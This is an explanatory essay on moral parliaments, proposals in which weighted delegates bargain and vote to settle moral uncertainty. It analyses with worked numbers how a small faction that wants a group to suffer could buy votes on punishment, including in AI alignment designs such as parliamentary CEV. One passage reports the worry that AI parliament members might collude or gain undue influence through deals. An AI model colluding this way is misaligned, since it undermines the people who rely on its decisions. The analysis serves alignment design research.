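# Vote trading in a moral parliament and the power of factions that want to punish

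## What a moral parliament is and why its delegates may trade votes

A moral parliament is a procedure for reaching one decision when several moral views disagree about what to do. Each view is assigned delegates in proportion to its weight, and the delegates bargain and then vote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2009 as advice to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, so his parliament is imaginary and its weights are that person's degrees of confidence. Other writers have since used the delegates to represent people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), for instance, describes an automated parliament in which an AI simulates stakeholders with different values and acts on what they decide. A parliament could also settle disagreements within coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI do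 what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further.

Unlike voters in an ordinary ballot, delegates may give up votes on questions that matter little to them in return for votes on questions that matter a great deal, so a small minority can sometimes win. Bostrom and those who developed his idea counted that as a strength. It is harder to say whether it is one in the following case.

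Suppose that 100 delegates have twelve motions before them, each a single question with two or more options. One motion concerns the treatment of a group that some delegates condemn, such as apostates or people guilty of some terrible crime. Ten delegates, the punitive faction, care about almost nothing else. They want this targeted group to suffer as an end in itself, and they are not bluffing to win concessions. The other ninety would on the whole prefer that nobody suffered, but they are "indifferent" for the purposes of bargaining because they have more at stake in the other eleven motions, which deal with the division of resources, the treatment of animals and so on. The ten offer to vote as the ninety please on those eleven motions in return for support on the punishment motion.

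Some details of the parliament, which its designers chose for other reasons, determine whether the ninety are likely to accept and what happens to the targeted group if they do.

### Two older answers to moral uncertainty

A person can know every relevant fact about how a pig lived and died and still not know whether eating it is wrong. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and a person's confidence in a moral theory is called her credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that the welfare of pigs counts too but that of clams is negligible, 10% that the welfare of all animals counts, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden outright. Of the three dishes on the menu, she would enjoy the pork pie most, then the linguine with clams, then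 the lentil curry.

The simplest advice is for Kira to follow her favourite theory, the one in which she has the highest credence. She would then eat the pie, although theories with 60% of her credence forbid it. The advice also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten varieties of it, and 10% in egoism. Each variety of utilitarianism has only 9%, so this person must live as an egoist. Adding up the credence behind each option instead of each theory fixes this problem (Kira would then order the linguine, which theories with 50% of her credence permit), but neither method accounts for stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give a simple example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Suppose a person has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is slightly better than B, and 49%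 in a theory on which A is enormously worse. If she follows her favourite theory, she picks A.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call the most popular procedure in the field, brings stakes in directly. Each theory scores each option, and the person weights the scores by her credences and adds them up:

EC(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x)

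Here pᵢ is her credence in theory i, and uᵢ(x) is the choiceworthiness of option x under that theory, or roughly how strong the moral reason is to choose it. She takes the option with the highest total. Kira probably orders the curry, because the theories that count against pork or clams do so strongly, and none counts much against lentils.

Under this method, a large enough score can overcome any credence above zero. Suppose you have 99% credence in a theory on which A beats B by 1 unit, and 1% in another on which B beats A by 1,000. The expected difference is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the method favours B. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of such procedures by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of a village that needs to clear a forest to feed itself. A minuscule credence that felling one tree is as wrong as killing many people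 would be enough to save the forest. A punitive theory could dominate in the same way. Someone with 1% credence that the suffering of the wicked is valuable would have to bring that suffering about if the value were large enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) rejects the method as a foundation partly on such grounds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less sure, and point out that it is unclear whether fanaticism is always a mistake and whether a decision theory can avoid it without serious drawbacks.

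A second difficulty, which explains much about how the parliament works, is that the sum makes sense only if all the theories score options on a common scale, and there is no accepted way to build one. For example, there is no agreed number of units of lost pleasure that equals one breach of an absolute prohibition. Doubling all of a theory's scores doubles its influence on the total without changing its own ranking of the options.

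### Bostrom's proposal

In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with his colleague Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) replaced the common scale with a negotiation. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor, not exactly correct and a bit under-determined, but said it still seemed to get things roughly right.

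In his example, a person gives 10% probability to total utilitarianism and 90% to moral egoism. The parliament mostly chooses what satisfies that person, but it makes concessions to the utilitarians on issues they think are especially important. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly.

Under ordinary majority rule, the egoists' ninety votes would win every motion, so they would have no reason to concede anything to the ten utilitarians. Bostrom therefore added what he called an extra trick, in which the delegates act as if the decision were a lottery and an action's probability equaled its share of the votes. Ten votes in a hundred then carry a 10% chance of winning. The egoists want the utilitarians' share of that chance on motions about how the person spends his evenings or furnishes his house. The utilitarians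 care little about those motions, so they can give up their votes on them in return for votes on the motion about charity. The parliament actually always takes the action with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this.

The delegates in this exchange don't need to compare utilitarian units with egoist units, because each one only compares motions by his own theory. In a moral parliament, a view's "stake" in a motion is how much it gains or loses on that motion relative to what it gains or loses on the others. Delegates who insist that a motion is infinitely important get no extra seats for it, which Newberry and Ord present as a protection against fanaticism, but they can use all their bargaining power on that one motion.

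Bostrom left two gaps that bear on the punitive case. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a follow-up comment in which he wrote that the imaginary parliamentarians should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had not fully specified what this excluded. Nor had they defined a rule for setting the agenda. Even a fully specified ban on blackmail would do little about the ten delegates described above. A blackmailer threatens to do something he has no independent wish to do, whereas these delegates want the suffering itself and would vote for it even if threatening to do so could not influence anyone.

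### Newberry and Ord's rules

Twelve years later, Newberry and Ord turned the sketch into something closer to a procedure. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Delegates first negotiate. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options within a motion, or agree to vote for a compromise they all find acceptable. Each delegate then votes for one option. Newberry and Ord call their voting rule proportional chances voting, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

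The rule resembles what voting theorists call random dictator, in which one randomly chosen voter decides. Newberry and Ord reject the name because their delegates bargain before they vote, so the winning ballot may well be for a compromise that the delegate chose with other people's preferences and power in mind.

A real lottery would occasionally select an option that almost no delegate supported. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord follow Bostrom in stipulating that the delegates negotiate and vote as though a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. They concede that members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but in an imaginary parliament we can stipulate that they don't. They think this hidden plurality rule keeps the incentive to compromise and removes the risk that an option with almost no support wins.

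The two rules can produce very different outcomes from the same ballots. Suppose the motion on the targeted group has three options: leave the group alone, restrict its freedom, or make it suffer. The first row below shows 100 delegates voting for their first choices. In the second row, the punitive faction has gained 25 votes by bargaining, 17 from delegates who would have left the group alone and 8 from delegates who would have restricted its freedom.

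| Votes: leave alone / restrict / make suffer | If the lottery really decides | Under the hidden plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 10% chance that the group suffers | The group is left alone for certain |
| 33 / 32 / 35 | 35% chance that the group suffers | The group suffers for certain |

In the first row, the hidden rule protects the group completely. A contributor to the LessWrong thread noticed more generally that when a motion has only two possible options, a small enough minority can never win it, no matter how strongly its members feel, and they will never find this out. The other delegates do not know this either. They believe that the ten votes carry a 10% chance of something they would hate, so they may make concessions to remove a danger that does not exist.

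In the second row the same rule works against the group. Sixty-five delegates vote against making it suffer, but it suffers anyway because they split their votes between "restrict" and "leave alone". Three of them could have prevented this by switching from "restrict" to "leave alone", which would have made the count 36 to 29 to 35. They had no reason to switch because they believed in the lottery, where the chance of suffering would stay at 35% whichever of the two options they chose, so each voted for the one he preferred. If they had known the true rule, they would have combined their votes behind one option.

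### Why minority influence counted as a merit

Newberry and Ord give two good reasons for wanting small groups of delegates to have some power. The first is the tyranny of the majority. Under plurality voting, any bloc with more than half the votes controls every decision, so a person with 51% credence in a theory would act as though the other 49% did not exist. Proportional chances voting uses a more intuitive rule that gives each option a chance of selection equal to its share of the support.

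The other reason is that the lottery makes compromise attractive even to large parties. Any option that receives votes could win, so a delegate from the largest party has cause to look for something that the smallest party would accept in place of an option he dreads. Kira's dinner shows the intended effect. Her parliament has 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates for her four views. Delegates for all but the human-welfare view want to bargain votes away from the pie, and the ten who speak for all animals want to bargain votes away from the clams. Hardly any delegates mind lentils much. Newberry and Ord think that curry is the most plausible result, but they call this a reasonable assessment and not a derivation, because the story does not say how much each view minds each dish.

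In these examples the minority wants something that most readers find harmless or admirable, such as research on existential risks or fewer clam deaths. The rules are the same whatever a minority wants, so ten delegates who want a group of people to suffer have the same votes, and the same standing in the negotiation, as ten who want the person to give to charity.

Bostrom thought the model would let a minority view pursue unusual strategies aggressively so long as these did not infringe too much on what other major theories "deem centrally important". In the post, this proviso describes how he expected the bargaining to turn out, and no rule of the parliament enforces it. An infringement fails only if the delegates on the other side care enough to use their votes against it. In the opening case, the ninety object to the suffering but do not consider it central, so the faction can hope to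 trade votes with them. The targeted group does consider it central, but may have few delegates or none.

### Two routes for a punitive faction

Delegates cannot make a deal of any kind when the parliament has only one motion to decide and only two options. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers a person with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. Every shift in the odds that helps one side hurts the other, so the result is a lottery with a 90% chance of eating meat, however serious the wrong may be. A punitive faction in the same position would have a 10% chance of getting its way, and could improve on that only if there were another motion or another option.

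A faction can trade votes when there is more than one motion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman, Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The utilitarian side slightly prefers killing one to letting two die and cares very much about extinction. The common-sense side slightly prefers giving to the homeless and is horrified by the killing. On a scale from −10 to +10, tossing a coin for each choice gives both sides an expected score of 0. If each side gives way on the choice it cares less about, Jenny kills nobody and gives the money to preventing extinction, and both sides score +9. This gain is possible only if the two choices are decided together. Students of legislatures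 call such a trade logrolling. A punitive faction would use it by giving up its votes on resources, animals and everything else in return for votes on punishment.

The other route is a compromise within the motion on punishment, which requires a third option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model this too, with one option that scores 1 for the first theory and 0 for the second, another that scores 0 and 1, and a compromise that scores 0.7 for both. With equal numbers of delegates, a lottery between the two extremes gives each side an expected score of 0.5, so both do better by voting for the compromise. The lottery is the fallback, the outcome the parties expect if their talks fail (bargaining theorists call it the "disagreement point"). In the punitive case, the fallback includes a 10% chance that the targeted group suffers terribly. Delegates who dread that chance might agree to a lesser but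 certain penalty if the faction votes for it as well.

How good a compromise has to be depends on how bad the fallback is. Rethink Priorities gives an example that it classes as a trade, though it is really a bargain within a single motion. One donor supports gun rights, another supports gun control, and their gifts cancel out. Both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, even if neither rates Oxfam highly, because otherwise they achieve nothing. The same reasoning applies to delegates who face a punitive faction. The worse the punishment it would vote for, the harsher the lesser penalty they have reason to accept instead. Newberry and Ord's rules allow any delegate, including a punitive one, to put that penalty on the ballot.

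## Deciding whom the delegates represent and which motions are joined

Both routes require a punitive faction in the parliament, and delegates cannot trade votes across motions that the parliament considers one at a time. The designer settles both matters early, usually without thinking about punishment, by choosing whether delegates represent moral theories or people and whether the parliament considers motions separately or together.

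### From one person's theories to everyone's wishes

Bostrom's parliament advises one person, whereas CEV is meant to guide an AI that acts on behalf of everybody. Yudkowsky proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), five years before Bostrom's post, and later restated it for the website Arbital.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the AI should act on what people would want if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does, had considered all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. For example, if a friend asks you for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because you suppose he would ask for it if he knew. "Coherent" means the AI acts only where most people, improved in this way, would agree. Nearly everyone might want protection from a murderous machine, but no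 amount of reflection would make people agree on pizza toppings, so the AI provides only the protection.

Some disagreements, such as how to treat animals, are harder to leave alone. For these the article cites Bostrom's parliament, where vegans need not seize control of the AI to protect animals because they can use much of their limited influence on that one decision. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it.

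The article also gives two reasons for not giving animals votes of their own. Their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and since not everyone cares about animals, it seems fair that those who do should use their own share of influence to protect them. Animals are thus safe only if someone with votes will use them on the animals' behalf. The same is true of the dead and of artificial minds not yet built, since CEV gives votes only to living humans. A faction that wanted to hurt any of these groups would face opposition only from voters who care about them.

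All this assumes that the majority has little at stake. Arbital considers the opposite case, in which 90% of people would so enjoy owning artificial people as slaves that a horrified minority could not outbid them, and grants that a parliament would not help there. The original text does not consider a majority with little at stake and a minority that wants someone hurt, but the argument about vegans applies equally to that minority. If most people would not give up much to spare apostates, a small group that longs for apostates to suffer should be able to get its way.

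### Whether a moral theory would want people hurt

Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to parliamentary CEV in a 2023 note. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that the parliament became a different thing when Yudkowsky borrowed it from Bostrom. Bostrom's version starts from one person's theories and a situation and determines which actions are permissible for that person, while Yudkowsky's starts from billions of people and produces an AI.

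Cederborg concedes that a moral theory could refer to a rival theory and require hurting it as much as possible, and that such a theory would dominate Bostrom's parliament too. He would be very surprised to find one in the mind of someone trying to resolve her moral uncertainty, but he considers it guaranteed that some of billions of humans will want others hurt. The options also differ, because a person chooses among actions she is already considering, which seldom include torture, while the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind could do almost anything to almost anyone.

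Cederborg's claim about single minds is too strong, because a theory can imply that people should be hurt without mentioning any other theory. Retributivism holds that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that their suffering is good or at least fitting even if it deters nobody. Many thoughtful people give it some credence. Suppose a judge has 20% credence in retributivism and 80% in views on which suffering is bad whoever undergoes it. Twenty of her hundred delegates want the burglar in front of her to suffer in prison. If her parliament must also settle what she eats and how much she gives to charity, the twenty can offer their votes on those motions in return for votes on the sentence. They have nothing against utilitarianism or utilitarians. The burglar has no delegates of his own, because nobody in this parliament represents a person.

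The judge's case is milder than the opening one mainly because of what retributivists believe. Most think a punishment should fit the crime, so the twenty would themselves vote against torturing a burglar, and they don't want to hurt the innocent. A judge's powers are also limited. But the parliament's rules impose neither of these limits. If the judge gave some credence to a theory on which burglars deserve endless torment, that theory would have delegates too.

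Religion can come closer to the combination that Cederborg thinks so unlikely. Someone who is losing her faith may have 70% credence that there is no God and 30% in a creed on which unbelievers deserve to suffer. That creed condemns people who hold her other view, and will condemn her too if she loses her faith completely. Many such creeds leave the punishment to God, so their delegates have nothing to ask of her. If the creed assigns punishment to human courts, its delegates have a motion to try to pass.

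Punitive delegates are much more likely when delegates represent people instead of theories, but a parliament of theories can have them too. If only one person in ten million wanted others to suffer for its own sake, a population of eight billion would include about 800 such people. Some people almost certainly do want this, but a designer can't infer from that how much they could obtain. At one in ten million, they would hold too few seats to have much to trade, although Cederborg thinks that even a tiny group could dominate the bargaining if it were hateful and determined enough.

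The distribution of opinion matters as well as the average. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10% credence in a punitive theory and 90% in theories that oppose it. If each sends a delegate who votes as that person would on balance, perhaps no delegate will vote to punish. If instead 100 people are wholly convinced of the punitive theory and the other 900 reject it, average credence is still 10%, but the parliament has 100 punitive delegates. A parliament of theories weighted by average credence would give the punitive theory a tenth of the seats in both cases.

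Some advocates of having delegates represent people think it is a merit that this approach makes room for unusual aims. John (2025) favours a "real life moral parliament", in which outcomes depend on how many people care about something and how much they care. He says that whatever you value would have some place in the long-term future, "no matter what it is". If he means this literally, the suffering of apostates would have a place too, provided someone values it.

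### Deciding motions one at a time or together

The vegans in Arbital's example protect animals with influence they might have used on other issues, so the parliament must be considering those issues at the same time. Newberry and Ord discuss how much a parliament should take on at once. It could meet to decide about a single dinner, about dinners in general, or, if it meets only once, about every choice in a person's life.

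They find a dilemma here. Without trades across motions, the person may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every one of her theories, than another series she could have made. The numbers below give an example with three theories of equal weight. Each column uses its own theory's scale, and rejecting a proposal scores 0.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first proposal | −3 | +1 | +1 |
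| Accept the second proposal | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Accept the third proposal | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Accept all three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Two thirds of the delegates favour each proposal. Under the hidden plurality rule, the person accepts all three, and every theory ends up at −1 instead of the 0 it would get if the person rejected them all. Delegates who met to discuss all three proposals at once would notice this and agree to reject them.

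Separate decisions can also be inconsistent. Newberry and Ord borrow an example from voting theory, the Condorcet cycle. Three theories of equal weight rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever option the parliament chooses, another would beat it. The result of a series of two-way votes therefore depends on their order, which gives whoever sets the agenda power over the outcome.

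Joining motions reduces these problems, and a single decision about everything removes them, but nobody could work out what the parliament would then decide. Twelve motions with two options each produce 4,096 possible packages, and thirty produce more than a billion. Newberry and Ord therefore rely on common sense and would convene the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options.

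Greaves and Cotton-Barratt meet the same difficulty in their own model, which uses a standard bargaining formula called the Nash solution. They call the narrow way of describing a decision a "small world" and the wider way a "grand world". Under the narrow description, Jenny should toss a coin for each of her two choices, about killing and charity, but under the wider one she should strike a bargain. They find this troubling because the widest description is impractical and there is no principled reason to prefer any particular narrower one. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem so long as every theory agrees that the issues are separable, because the scores for each choice then add up and the best package consists of the best option in each choice.

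The case for joining motions is weaker for someone worried about punitive factions. In the arguments for joining, one series of choices is better than another if every theory ranks it higher, or if every delegate prefers it where delegates stand for people. The burglar's own preferences don't count. The trade in the opening case could therefore be an improvement by this standard, because all 100 delegates prefer the result, and still leave the targeted group in agony. A parliament that takes motions separately misses improvements of this kind along with harmless ones.

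On the other hand, separate motions can leave a targeted group defenceless. Suppose 55 delegates would mildly like the group to suffer and 45 are horrified by the idea. In a separate vote between two options, the group is certain to lose under the hidden plurality rule. If the motions were joined, the 45 could give way on other matters in return for six votes and win by 51 to 49. The vegans would need to be able to trade in the same way against a majority that slightly preferred cheap meat. A designer could put the motion on punishment to a separate vote and join all the others, but this would prevent the group's defenders, as well as its enemies, from trading for votes on punishment.

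Voting on motions separately isn't enough to keep them separate. Newberry and Ord let delegates introduce new options, so a delegate could add "fund the hospitals and make the apostates suffer" to a motion about resources, joining two motions into one. Delegates who expect to meet again can also promise each other votes at the next session. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids this second problem because it appears when a decision arises and need not exist afterwards. A standing parliament would need a rule that options keep to the motion's subject, and some way to make promises about later votes worthless.

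### What proposals for AI systems specify

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed an early parliament for language models. Its delegates represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and they deal with one question at a time. Each delegate consists of three models. One writes an answer, another rewrites the other delegates' answers, and the third gives every finished answer a score between 0 and 1. The parliament picks the answer A with the highest total:

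S(A) = w₁s₁(A) + w₂s₂(A) + … + wₙsₙ(A)

Here wⱼ is the credence in theory j and sⱼ(A) is the score from that theory's delegate. The paper mentions proportional chances voting, but this formula leaves the delegates no votes to trade. The formula is closer to maximising expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale. A delegate with a weight of 0.1 can move an answer's total by at most 0.1, and cannot save its influence for a question that matters more under its theory. A punitive delegate of that weight could change the result only where the others were nearly indifferent.

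A punitive delegate could still bargain within a question. Every delegate rewrites every other delegate's answer, and training rewards changes that the others score highly, so a punitive delegate might work a modest penalty into an answer about theft. Ouwerx and colleagues suggest adding a framework of justice that gives people "what they morally deserve". Their original three theories leaned toward leniency. In the examples that taught the models how to score, human raters scoring for deontology gave full marks to the answer that the state should not execute anyone, even for heinous crimes, although Kant, the best-known deontologist, defended the execution of murderers. The experiments covered only the scoring, on 20 test questions, so they provide no evidence about what compromises the delegates would reach.

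The paper leaves both design choices open to change. Delegates could instead represent a company's investors and customers, or countries negotiating a treaty. Ouwerx and colleagues also repeat Newberry and Ord's dilemma, and propose testing larger sets of decisions or showing the delegates past evaluations. They do not say whether delegates could then concede one decision in return for another.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, worry instead that an AI might abandon good values when it meets an argument that natural selection produced those values and that they do not track moral truth. They doubt that AI should be aligned with human preferences, partly because humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. Their parliament consists of AIs with deliberately different outlooks, for example three copies of GPT-4 fine-tuned to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist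 and a believer in common-sense morality. It acts only when agreement is high.

Dale and Saad leave open whether the members may debate and make deals. They warn that deals could lead to collusion or give some members undue influence, and suggest independent voting as one remedy. They do not discuss whether motions may be joined, though this matters a good deal if the parliament requires consensus. A single punitive member could not then pass a punishment, but it could block everything else. If motions could be joined and deals were allowed, that member could demand a concession on punishment in return for its consent to something urgent. Independent voting would prevent this trade. Their own suggested test combines a harm and a benefit in one motion, since the members vote on whether to kill a (hypothetical) human in exchange for a slightly larger budget.

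More recent work often represents people. A prompt for "virtual bargaining" in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instructs a language model to list everyone involved in a situation and the possible ways of handling it, and asks what each person would consent to. The model must also assume that its answer need not set a precedent, because the parties can renegotiate every new case, so the motions are separate. A person whom others want to punish is one of the bargainers and can refuse, though he might accept a lesser penalty if he feared a worse one. Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes an "artificial democracy" that uses a personalised model of each person's preferences and updates the system as values change. A punitive faction in such a system could grow after the designers had estimated its size.

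Parliamentary CEV makes the broadest choice on both questions. Its delegates represent all living people, and although Arbital gives no rule for grouping motions, its description of spending one's share of influence makes sense only if they are joined. An AI that will shape the whole future faces something close to Newberry and Ord's decision about everything. Their practical objection is weaker in this case because a superintelligence would work out the decision. Trade across motions also becomes hard to distinguish from bargaining within a motion, since every deal is a choice between packages that cover everything.

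The table assumes that the parliament allows deals and that a bargain within a motion has a third option to settle on.

| Delegates stand for | Motions | Example | Routes open to a punitive faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theories | Separate | Ouwerx and colleagues | Bargain within a motion, if a punitive theory has any weight |
| Moral theories | Joined | Jenny's two choices | Both routes, if a punitive theory has any weight |
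| People | Separate | The "virtual bargaining" prompt | Bargain within a motion, if anyone involved wants another to suffer |
| People | Joined | Parliamentary CEV | Both routes, with some punitive delegates almost certain |

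## Calculating whether a punitive faction can buy the vote on punishment

When a parliament combines its motions, ten punitive delegates can offer their votes on everything else in return for votes on punishment. Their chances depend on how many votes they have to offer, how much the other delegates ask for in return, and whether anyone makes a competing offer.

The three cases below are illustrations with invented numbers, although parts of them have precedents. The set-up resembles one that a contributor proposed in the 2014 LessWrong thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. In that proposal, 100 delegates who know one another's stakes vote on ten bills, and a majority decides each bill. In these cases, each motion has two options, and the delegates believe that proportional chances voting will decide it, as Newberry and Ord recommend. A trade is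 an outright sale, so the buyer casts the vote and the seller can't go back on the deal. Another contributor to the thread favoured sales for that reason. If delegates only promised their votes and the motions came up one after another, a delegate who had already received his side of a bargain could break his word.

### Why a trade can suit both sides

Under proportional chances voting, each of the 100 votes on a motion adds one percentage point to its option's chance of winning, no matter how many votes that option already has. A delegate can therefore value a vote at 1% of his stake in the motion.

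Suppose an indifferent delegate has 6 units at stake in the motion on animals and 2 in the motion on punishment. A punitive delegate, on his own scale, has 1 unit at stake in animals and 50 in punishment, and they disagree about both motions. The punitive delegate trades his vote on animals for the indifferent delegate's vote on punishment. The indifferent delegate gains 0.06 on animals and loses 0.02 on punishment, while the punitive delegate gains 0.50 on punishment and loses 0.01 on animals.

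They could also have agreed on a different price. Let r be the number of votes on animals that the punitive delegate pays for one vote on punishment. The indifferent delegate gains if r is more than 2/6, and the punitive delegate gains if r is less than 50/1. In general, a trade suits both sides when

(indifferent delegate's stake in punishment ÷ his stake in the other motion) < r < (punitive delegate's stake in punishment ÷ his stake in the other motion)

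Each ratio compares two stakes of the same delegate, so we still don't need to put the two delegates' stakes on a common scale. Multiplying all of the punitive delegate's numbers by a million would leave his ratio at 50.

The left-hand ratio, called c in the rest of this section, is the lowest price at which an indifferent delegate will sell. In the example, c is one third. It doesn't rise as more delegates sell. The seller of the ninetieth vote loses exactly as much as the seller of the first, even though the group's chance of suffering has by then risen from 10% to 99%. If the price is above c, indifferent delegates have reason to keep selling until they run out of votes or the faction runs out of things to offer.

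Under majority rule, by contrast, a vote matters only if it tips the result. A contributor to the thread pointed out that a vote is therefore worth nothing in a trade once the motion is no longer close. The lottery was designed to remove this effect, but the same contributor wondered whether that was wise, since delegates might then give up influence on contested issues to press harder on settled ones. A motion that splits the delegates ninety to ten would normally count as settled.

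### Case 1: nobody defends the group

The parliament's 100 delegates vote on ten motions, one of which is whether to punish a particular group. Ten delegates want that group to suffer and care about almost nothing else. Each has a vote on the other nine motions, so together they have 90 votes to trade. The other 90 delegates agree with one another about those nine motions, have equal stakes in each, and mildly prefer that the group be left alone.

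| Price of one vote on punishment, in votes on other motions | Votes the faction buys | Votes for suffering | Chance of suffering that the delegates expect | What happens under the hidden plurality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100% | The group suffers |
| 2 | 45 | 55 | 55% | The group suffers |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 40% | The group is left alone |
| 9 | 10 | 20 | 20% | The group is left alone |

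To reach 51 votes, the faction has to buy 41, which it can do at any price up to 90/41, or about 2.2. The delegates don't know that this price matters, because they believe a lottery will decide the outcome. The faction therefore buys as many votes as it can, and whether it passes the halfway mark is an accident.

For a faction with share p of the delegates, K other motions and a price of r, the share of the vote on punishment is

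p(1 + K/r), up to a maximum of 1.

Winning the vote on punishment quickly becomes harder as the faction shrinks. Five delegates have 45 votes to trade and need 46 more on punishment, so they must receive slightly more than one vote for each vote they give up. A single delegate has nine votes to trade and needs 50, so the other delegates must be willing to give up more than five votes for each one they receive.

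A faction could not get round this limit by splitting the agenda into more motions. If a delegate broke the motion on resources into ten small ones, the faction would have ten times as many votes to trade there, but each would matter a tenth as much to the indifferent delegates, who would want at least ten times as many in return for a vote on punishment. The limit depends on how much those delegates have at stake in punishment compared with the other motions, however many motions there are. If an indifferent delegate has a total stake T in all other motions and a stake s in punishment, the most the faction can hope for is p(1 + T/s).

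This calculation quantifies Cederborg's worry that a tiny group of hateful people could dominate parliamentary CEV. If one person in ten million wants to punish, the faction can get half the votes only if everyone else cares at least five million times as much about all other matters combined as about the punishment. That seems far-fetched when the targets are a whole religious minority, but less so when the target is a single stranger, because most people would probably give up very little of their own future to protect someone they had never heard of.

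One contributor to the thread worried that a theory with a great deal at stake in a parliament's only decision would have nothing to bargain with. The contributor suggested adding dummy bills that nobody would carry out, without telling the delegates, but admitted that this was ugly. Dummy bills would help a theory that opposes some terrible wrong, but they would also make it easier for a punitive faction to buy the vote on punishment. The ninety would trade real votes on punishment for votes on bills that would have no effect.

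Something similar happens in Case 1 even without dummy bills. Under the hidden plurality rule, the ninety would win all nine of the other motions anyway, but they think the trade raises their chance of winning each one from 90% to 100%. At a price of two or less, they therefore give up the group's safety and get nothing for it. The trade leaves each of them worse off by his own standards, although it was sensible given what he knew.

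The deal also depends on how the ten would vote without a trade. The table assumes that they lean slightly against the ninety on the other motions and would vote that way. If they would abstain instead, the ninety already have every vote cast on those motions and no reason to trade for more. A punitive delegate with no opinion about resources could announce that he will vote against the ninety on that issue unless he gets something in return, but that is close to blackmail, which the imaginary delegates are not supposed to use. So if the rest of the parliament is united, a faction that cares only about punishment and makes no threats has no votes to offer that the others need.

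### What sets the price

A faction that cares only about punishment will accept any exchange rate it can meet, so the rate could be anything from c upwards, with no clear upper limit. Where it settles depends on how the ninety sellers behave. If they deal individually and undercut one another, the rate falls towards c. If they negotiate as a bloc, they can demand much more, and at 90 votes for one the whole faction could buy only one extra vote.

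One contributor to the thread argued that all votes would trade one for one. Every delegate has an incentive to exaggerate, because he gets more for giving up a vote he claims to care about intensely. If everyone claims to care as much as possible about everything, all votes look equally valuable. In Case 1, the faction would then get all 100 votes whenever c is below one, whether the ninety cared about the group nearly as much as about their other business or scarcely at all. Someone replied that this looked like a bug, since a delegate ought to be able to offer more votes for something others were reluctant to give up.

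The same reply suggested decreeing that delegates reveal their true stakes. Newberry and Ord also mention this possibility, saying that one could stipulate away the incentive to misrepresent preferences, just as one stipulates that the delegates don't know the real voting rule. Honesty wouldn't necessarily protect the group, because a faction that knows how little the ninety care can open with a very low offer. If delegates could bluff, they might pretend to care about the group to get more in return for each vote, and a faction with a fixed number of votes to trade would then get fewer of theirs.

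Bargaining theory offers a more definite answer. Greaves uses the Nash solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of each side's gain over the fallback, with each gain raised to the power of that side's credence. Apply this to Case 1, treating the ten as one party with a weight of 0.1 and the ninety as another with a weight of 0.9. The faction gives up its 10% chance on each of nine motions, which is worth 0.9 of one motion's stake to the ninety. In return it gets an extra chance y of seeing the group suffer, which costs the ninety cy. The solution maximises

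(0.9 − cy)^0.9 × y^0.1

and the answer is y = 0.09/c. The faction therefore pays 0.9 for 0.09/c, a price of 10c, or ten times the least that the ninety would have accepted. In general the price under this formula is c/p, so small factions suffer twice. They have fewer votes to sell and they pay more for each vote they buy.

The faction's share of the vote on punishment is then 0.1 + 0.09/c, where c is how much the ninety care about punishment relative to a typical other motion. If they care half as much, the faction ends with 28 votes. If they care a fifth as much, it ends with 55, and at a tenth or less it gets all 100. The faction wins a majority if they care less than about 22% as much.

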